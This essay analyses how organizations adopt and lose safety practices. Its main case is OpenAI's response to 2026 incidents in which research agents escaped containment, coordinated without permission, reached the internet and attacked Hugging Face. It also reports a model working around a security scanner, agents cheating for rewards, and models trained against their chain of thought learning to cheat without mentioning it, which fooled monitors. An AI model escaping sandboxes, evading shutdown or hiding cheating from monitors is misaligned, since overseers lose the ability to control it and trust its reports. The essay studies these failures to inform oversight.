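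The 30-minute rule addresses that problem more directly. On-call staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. The rule's effectiveness depends on what counts as a false alarm, because responders who trace an alert to an approved hacking test might still conclude that nothing is wrong. OpenAI's planned escalation rules would help, since the company intends them to cover unauthorized coordination between agents regardless of which test the agents are taking.

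### A second escape in September

The new safeguards were soon tested on September 20, when an internal research model got online from a restricted training environment and OpenAI paused training again (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours (Forkast, *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*, 2026). By then, American lawmakers were pushing for AI kill switches (Stan, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026).

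OpenAI had become much faster at noticing an escape than it had been in the summer. In May and June, agents reached the internet for weeks without any senior manager understanding what it meant. OpenAI's main weakness was now in stopping the model, which took far longer than the 30 minutes it had allowed for deciding whether an alarm was real.

In October, OpenAI described new offline environments in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had its strongest models attack these environments, and the models found more ways to escape, get online and communicate across tasks. OpenAI presented the work as the basis for resuming its most advanced training. Unlike the July 5 repair, the work included a search for holes that no agent had yet used in an incident.

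OpenAI's *Control Room*, listed under November 9 on the company's *Safety* news page, describes the central stopping system. The system tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI also designed it to stop the models if the system itself fails. OpenAI had said in August, before September's failed shutdown, that it was building tools to halt tests across the company, though the second escape probably made the project more urgent. The system would have been little use on June 27, when staff could have stopped the test but chose not to.

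On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* brought the safeguards together, grouped by whether a model is in research, in internal use or available to customers. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says training now takes place offline and work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model on the internet. Four months earlier, responders had decided case by case whether to stop work when agents were on the internet.

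### From a security problem to misaligned models

OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security problem. It filed its July 21 statement under "Security", called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", and listed strict infrastructure controls first among its actions. It mentioned the need for better alignment only in the last item.

By late August, OpenAI was instead blaming misalignment, in which it identified four patterns: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was slowing training because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", a remark reprinted in the newsletter thezvi. This explanation was less comfortable for OpenAI than a flaw in another company's software, because OpenAI found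 that its own training had sometimes rewarded models for probing their environment, which may have made the attack more likely.

Problemistic search predicts this order, since the symptom was a hole in a network. But a competent emergency team would also work in this order, because responders can close a network connection in an hour, while OpenAI took weeks to search millions of records of model behavior for the causes. The order alone therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's search was narrow.

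The July 5 response is better evidence because the search both began and ended near the symptom. Responders found a hole, closed it, restored the service and restarted the test two days later. OpenAI describes no attempt at that point to find out why agents had taken over the service, and the same kind of agents found another way out almost immediately. If urgency alone had determined the order of work, staff would have investigated the agents' behavior once the service was safe, or at least kept the test off until someone had.

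OpenAI had also reacted narrowly to an earlier failure. In a post from the same week as the first statement, OpenAI describes a long-running model that worked around a security scanner during internal use. OpenAI paused that use and rebuilt the safeguards so that a monitor would judge whole sequences of actions, not just single steps. This was a good fix for that setting, but OpenAI did not apply it to the hacking tests, where a persistent model had at least as much reason to look for a way around its limits.

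In its technical report, OpenAI offers an organizational reason for such gaps. It says the behavior of AI agents does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories", and that responding to it can require several specialist teams. A security team assigned to an agent's escape will naturally look for a hole in the network. General Motors had a similar problem when its engineers classified stalling cars as an inconvenience, although OpenAI's staff did recognize that they had an incident.

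After the August reports came out, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's most substantial new measures in October and November were still about containment, while its alignment work mostly extended methods it already had. OpenAI may have focused on containment because that is the part engineers know how to build.

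### Did the incident tell OpenAI anything new?

A manager weighing costs against benefits should change course when the evidence changes, and the attack provided new evidence. OpenAI says that its earlier controls balanced security against usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". By July 20 it knew that its agents would attack an outside company, that hundreds of them could work together, and that they could find previously unknown flaws. It also learned how outsiders would react. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more details within days, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the Alabama attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. OpenAI also had an early finding that Astra might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. Given all this, expensive monitoring and a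 pause in training could easily be justified, even to managers who had judged correctly in the spring.

This explains the August measures well but July 7 less well, because by then OpenAI's staff already had much of the technical evidence. They had seen agents coordinate without permission, reach the internet and take control of an internal service. A careful manager with all those facts would probably have kept the test off for a few more days.

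Perhaps nobody had all the facts, though. Suppose a break-in would cost OpenAI $100 million, and delaying the restart by two days would prevent it but cost $200,000. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 0.2 percent. Suppose also that staff put that chance at 1 in 10,000 before any warning, and that each of three warnings is ten times as likely if a break-in is coming as if nothing is wrong.

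| What the decision-maker knows | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 0.01% | $10,000 | Restart |
| One warning | 0.1% | $100,000 | Restart |
| All three warnings | 9% | $9.1 million | Delay |

Three people who each know of only one warning will all choose to restart, and each will be right given what that person knows. The calculation overstates the combined weight of the warnings because it treats them as independent, although they came from related behavior by similar agents. But the gap between $100,000 and $9.1 million is wide enough that even a large correction would not change the result.

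Cost-benefit reasoning and limited attention are therefore compatible here. Managers may have weighed the tradeoffs sensibly but not received the evidence because of how the company was structured. If so, OpenAI could have improved the decision without changing anyone's priorities, by making sure that whoever approved the restart saw the observations from May and June. The main reason for doubt is that OpenAI itself is the source of the claim that leaders didn't know about the message board, and leaders who restarted a dangerous test are better off if they didn't know. An outsider would need the incident tickets and messages from those days to check the claim.

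### How the other explanations do

Problemistic search explains the timing of the changes better than a steady weighing of costs and benefits. Staff made a small repair after an outage and large changes after a public disaster, although the outage had already exposed much of the danger. If OpenAI judged success by whether its systems were running, it was failing on July 5 and succeeding again on July 7. After July 20 it could not restore its performance by fixing one service, and the second escape in September kept attention on the failure. The theory also predicts that OpenAI will lose interest in safety changes once it goes long enough without an escape, but it's too early to check this.

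The idea that solutions exist before the problem fits the practices that OpenAI adopted fastest. It announced the wider monitoring requirement less than a month after discovering that its agents were responsible, which it could do because it already had monitors. The offline environments took about three months to appear and Control Room almost four. OpenAI says that many of the methods behind its higher alignment standards "were in development well before the incident". But staff studied the attack and chose methods that matched what had gone wrong, whereas in the garbage can model problems and solutions meet by chance. A manager weighing costs and benefits would also start with whatever was ready, so the pattern doesn't show why OpenAI did.

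OpenAI's written thresholds had little effect before the attack. The company never intended to release the research model that led the attack, and its Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The model therefore fell largely outside the rules, even though it could break into another company. This fits March and Simon's observation that staff do the work on the list first. OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases apply to training, and the company plans to extend the framework to training too.

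The incident can't show whether employees who have a solution ready get it adopted, because OpenAI has described its measures without saying who proposed them or what managers had turned down earlier. Someone at OpenAI may well have argued before July for monitoring the hacking tests, and that person would have been in a strong position on July 20. Without those details, it is also hard to tell how much any safeguard resulted from the incident and how much from plans that staff were already carrying out.

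Other companies also had this blind spot. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios. This fits an assumption shared across the industry that sandboxed tests need less monitoring than products, and it counts against explanations based on one careless team or one bad decision at OpenAI.

### What outsiders could examine

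OpenAI invited two outside groups to study the attack. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at its offices for six days over three visits. They originally had two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data, and gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) praises the company's openness and calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

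The terms kept the investigators from examining most of the organizational questions. OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records they saw dated from July 7 or later. These dates excluded the observations in May and the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes were also out of scope. The June 27 decision fell within that period, but the investigators were asked to explain the behavior of the agents, not the staff.

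OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public, apart from a general description of the terms, and it limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their judgments about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

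The report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did, but it reveals very little about why OpenAI's staff let them continue. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so METR's work doesn't confirm the company's account of its decisions either. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike, but as an adviser to its outside lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep findings confidential.

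In late July, about a month before its report came out, METR had proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents in which agents misbehave and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, as The Decoder reported. Such an investigation could also cover the company's decisions if its terms allowed. American air accident investigators routinely examine both the crew's actions and the airline's, and they can require the airline to hand over its records, a power METR lacks.

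State officials do have powers of that kind. Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents. If the on-call messages of June 27 and the approval of the July 7 restart become public, it will probably be through one of these cases. These records would show whether staff weighed the danger and accepted it, or never thought the test was dangerous.

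## Why adopted practices weaken

OpenAI's wider monitoring requirement, its 30-minute rule and its offline training environments are all less than six months old. The company adopted them while state officials, reporters and its own staff were paying close attention, and that attention won't last. Managers can stop letting a test block releases, then stop requiring it, and finally leave it to whoever still cares. More often, practices weaken without anyone repealing them, because people turn to other goals, daily work drifts from the written policy, promised resources don't arrive, or staff carry out the practice wrongly without noticing.

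### Drug companies after a serious error

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, tried to explain why organizations change after a disaster and later change back. They based their model on NASA's two space shuttle accidents and tested it on 146 pharmaceutical companies. According to UT Austin (2016), Haunschild's university, serious errors led to safety withdrawals, refusals by the Food and Drug Administration to approve a new drug, or new boxed warnings. Polidoro writes in Avnet's *Never Again…* that 33 percent of these companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004.

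After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, ran larger clinical trials and published more articles about the results, according to *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* in Becker's Hospital Review. This caution later faded, for reasons that UT Austin says include staff turnover, reorganizations, new executives, impatient investors and long periods without an error.

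Haunschild and colleagues argue that a serious error leads a company to focus more on safety and less on other goals, such as innovation. This helps explain why its focus later shifts back. A drug company that files fewer patents will eventually have fewer new products, and its investors will complain. The moving aspiration level could explain why managers get used to a safer record, but not why neglecting other goals leads them to return to those goals.

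The measures are indirect, though. A company that withdraws a profitable drug has less money for research, so its patent count might fall even if nobody's attention had shifted. Regulators may also demand larger trials after an error. Some of the later decline in caution may be sensible if the company has found and fixed the fault. The study gives stronger evidence that companies swing between goals than that they become as dangerous as they were before.

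### Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook went through such a cycle in about nine weeks. Before the US election of November 2020, staff prepared temporary "break glass" measures. These could slow the spread of posts that software flagged as likely to break the rules, and stop the site from recommending political groups. After the vote, as false claims of fraud spread, Facebook also gave more prominence to publishers that scored well on an internal measure of news quality. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel reported in The New York Times' *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020) that some employees wanted to keep this calmer version of the News Feed. An executive replied that the company had never planned to make such changes permanent.

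Facebook reversed the news change in December. That month it also broke up its civic integrity team, which had worked on election risks, and moved its members to other teams. When a crowd stormed the Capitol on January 6, 2021, the company turned several of the emergency measures back on.

Frances Haugen, who had worked on that team, later accused Facebook of dropping the measures to put growth ahead of safety. The company said it had adjusted them as signs of danger on its platform changed, and had kept some in place into February. It made one measure permanent and no longer recommends political groups.

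Facebook had a reasonable case for ending emergency controls at some point, because blunt filters also suppress legitimate posts. Ending them in December is harder to defend, because the election result was still in dispute. There was also a commercial motive. Roose and his coauthors describe an earlier test in which Facebook demoted posts that users would probably consider "bad for the world". People then opened Facebook less often, so the company chose a weaker version. The public record doesn't show whether managers in December had stopped thinking about unrest or had decided that more caution would cost too much.

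### NASA between two accidents

NASA's reforms took much longer to fade. After losing Challenger in 1986, the agency grounded its shuttles for 32 months. Engineers redesigned the booster joint that had failed, adding a third O-ring and heaters. NASA also created a safety office at its Washington headquarters and moved control of the shuttle program there from the Johnson Space Center in Houston. It flew its next 87 missions without losing a shuttle.

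On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart during reentry, killing all seven people on board. During the launch 16 days earlier, insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit the left wing and made a hole that later let in hot gas. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Several conditions from before the Challenger accident had returned, including schedule pressure and "a silent safety program".

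Over the previous decade, the shuttle program had lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power. In 1996 NASA moved control of the program back to Houston, restoring an arrangement that the Challenger commission had considered flawed. Managers were also trying to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004. In 2000, after wiring and engine trouble on a flight, an outside team had warned NASA not to accept a risk just because earlier missions had succeeded.

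The 87 safe flights after Challenger were weaker evidence that NASA's reforms had worked than they seemed. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 percent on each flight, NASA still had a 42 percent chance of completing all of them without a loss (0.99^87). The people who remembered Challenger were also leaving. At a turnover of 8 percent a year, for example, only 24 of every 100 employees from 1986 would still have been there 17 years later.

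Foam had come off the shuttle's external tank on most flights for which NASA had pictures. In October 2002 a piece from the same part of the tank struck one of the boosters. NASA had formally classified earlier known losses from that spot as in-flight anomalies, but this time managers only assigned someone to study the problem, and they flew two more missions before the study was due, the second of which was Columbia's. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damaged wing, and managers didn't pursue the requests. Engineers had to show that something was wrong before managers would act, as they had on the night before Challenger's launch.

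The board's reading drew partly on earlier research, since Diane Vaughan, who had written the best-known study of Challenger, worked with its investigators. Accident investigators also tend to find the lapses that preceded an accident and miss identical ones that did no harm. But the budget figures and the reorganizations don't depend on anyone's interpretation. The redesigned joint, meanwhile, never caused another accident. It was built into every booster, so it stayed in use whether or not anyone remembered why it was there.

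### Policies that stay on paper

NASA's safety office still existed in 2003. The Challenger commission had wanted the head of the office to have direct authority over safety across the agency. But the Columbia board found that the office mainly set policy and gave advice, and that safety staff elsewhere were funded by the programs they were checking. NASA's rules also required the managers in charge of a mission to meet every day, but they met five times during Columbia's 16-day flight.

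In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan called this kind of gap between formal policy and daily work "decoupling." They argued that organizations set up offices and procedures partly because outsiders expect them to. A school with certified teachers and an official curriculum looks like a proper school, and parents and governments support it. But following every formal rule would get in the way of the work, so the organization keeps the rules separate from the work. The gap can last without anyone lying, because the organization avoids close inspection and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

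If Meyer and Rowan are right, safety practices should decouple from written policy most easily where outsiders can read the policy but can't see the work. Much of what AI developers do fits that description. Decoupling is therefore hard to document from outside, and the known cases tend to involve something outsiders could see.

In March 2025, for example, Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, a document describing what a model can do and how its makers tested it. Fortune (2025) noted that Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and be open about its risk assessments. Google DeepMind replied that it had tested the model before release. If so, this was an unusual form of decoupling, because staff did the work but left out the public paperwork. Google published a model card in April,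 so its promise had weakened to one of eventual disclosure.

Meta's plan to automate product reviews risks weakening them. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) described internal documents about how the company checks new features for harm. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would list the risks and the requirements for launch. The teams would then verify that they had met those requirements. Up to 90 percent of reviews would be handled this way, according to heise online's *Internal documents*. Meta was also considering automating reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods.

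Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". In an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations". Meta said in the interview that the changes had nothing to do with replacing human review and would help it handle a growing number of rules.

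Automation could make the reviews better. Imagine that reviewers have 1,000 hours to check 1,000 updates, 50 of them harmful. They are rushed and miss 10 of the harmful ones. If software takes over 900 updates, the reviewers can spend ten hours on each of the other 100. Suppose they then miss only 2 harmful updates. The change is an improvement as long as the software wrongly clears fewer than 8 harmful updates. But the software relies on questionnaires filled in by product teams, which want to launch. A former employee told NPR that engineers are not privacy experts.

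Outside rules shaped Meta's plan to automate reviews. Ha (2025), in *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments*, notes that a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission requires Meta to review its products for privacy risks, so it can't stop reviewing them. The agreement evidently did not prevent Meta from planning to automate many of the reviews. The plan made an exception for the European Union, where, according to heise online, the law is stricter.

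### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A practice can also fail for lack of resources while the policy behind it stays in force. In 2023, OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to that amount.

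The team got its computing power through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, but leaders routinely turned the team down. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how it would count the 20 percent. These are three ways to read the pledge, in percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023:

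| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full share every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| An equal part each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

On the last reading, OpenAI could give the team almost nothing for three years without breaking the pledge. The pledge also referred to a fixed amount of computing power, so if the company's capacity tripled, the original 20 percent would be less than 7 percent of the new total.

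OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after less than a year, and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted to fire Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. That fits the coalition view, in which a group's share depends on its bargaining strength. But one source said the shortage had existed from the start, and leaders were turning down requests far below the amount they had promised. This makes it less likely that they ever planned to deliver it on an even schedule.

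Kahn's sources were anonymous and mostly sympathetic to the team, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Still, the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike said much the same under his own name. In terms of the four stages, OpenAI announced the 20 percent share but never put it into practice. Every quarter, the team had to compete for the resources again with colleagues who had products to launch.

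### Mistakes in carrying out a practice

Staff can also believe they are following a practice when they aren't. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitors read it for signs that a model is cheating or planning harm. If training penalizes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it, so developers try to hide the reasoning from the grading system.

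In a small training run that was not part of any product, Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reprints the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26 percent more common in the solutions. The rate of silent cheating rose from 11.2 percent of cases to 36.4 percent.

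If the 26 percent rise reflects how often the model cheated, monitoring its reasoning would give a very misleading picture.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Times the model cheats | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Times it mentions this in its reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Times it cheats silently | 112 | 459 |

The monitor would detect about 10 percent less cheating when there was actually 26 percent more. In a comparable run where the grading system no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this comparison involves only two small runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

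Anthropic repeatedly made a similar mistake with models it was using. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the model's reasoning to the grading system in about 8 percent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had gone unnoticed in two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already found and disclosed a separate, much smaller error of this type in Opus 4.6.

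Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random samples of the grading system's input. If 8 percent of samples contain the error, 100 random samples have a 99.98 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.92^100). For the smaller error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, the chance would have been under 1 percent. A reliable process for catching faulty tasks before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

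If Anthropic cared much about the result, carefully weighing the effort against the benefit would surely have favored such an easy check. Redwood Research acknowledges that Anthropic may not have cared much, since it relied little on written reasoning when assessing the models' risks. Outsiders learned of the errors only because Anthropic reported them.

In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then used a new automated detection system and discovered that it had made the same mistake with several released models, despite a policy against it. Before that system existed, the policy had depended on every team remembering it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which found no clear damage to the usefulness of the models' reasoning.

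### What keeps a practice in place

Some safety practices get stronger over time. American airliners have carried ground-proximity warnings since the 1970s. Early versions gave so many false alarms that some pilots ignored them, which could have made the device a formality. Its makers kept improving it, and in the 1990s introduced a version that compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and warns the crew much earlier. Some airlines bought it voluntarily, and in 2000 the FAA required such systems on turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats, giving owners of existing aircraft until 2005 to install them.

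The warning had outside enforcement, worked automatically, and was the permanent responsibility of a manufacturer that profited from improving it. Enforcement probably did the most to spread it, since most airlines had waited for the FAA's rule. Automation did more to keep it working from day to day, because the device checks the altimeter on every flight, even after 87 safe ones.

An airline would also have to break the law to stop using the device, whereas the Superalignment team's computing power ran out unless managers approved more. A practice that continues by default can last through a long period when no one in charge is thinking about it. But it may also continue unchanged after the problem has changed, so someone still has to be responsible for it.

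Commercial benefit can also help keep a practice in place without a law. Developers still train their models on human feedback because customers like the results. But this protects only the parts of a practice that customers notice, and a measure that is profitable one year may lose money the next.

Microsoft's security program had most of these supports and lasted only in part. The Security Development Lifecycle is still compulsory, with central staff and automated tools behind it. But in 2014 the company dissolved its Trustworthy Computing group and moved the work into other divisions. In 2023 hackers linked to China got into the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), a federal panel, called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and found that the company had drifted from the priorities in Gates's 2002 memo. A manager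 can check whether a team has scanned its code much more easily than whether it still puts security ahead of new features when the two conflict.

In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent employees a memo much like Gates's, telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. This time the company also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.
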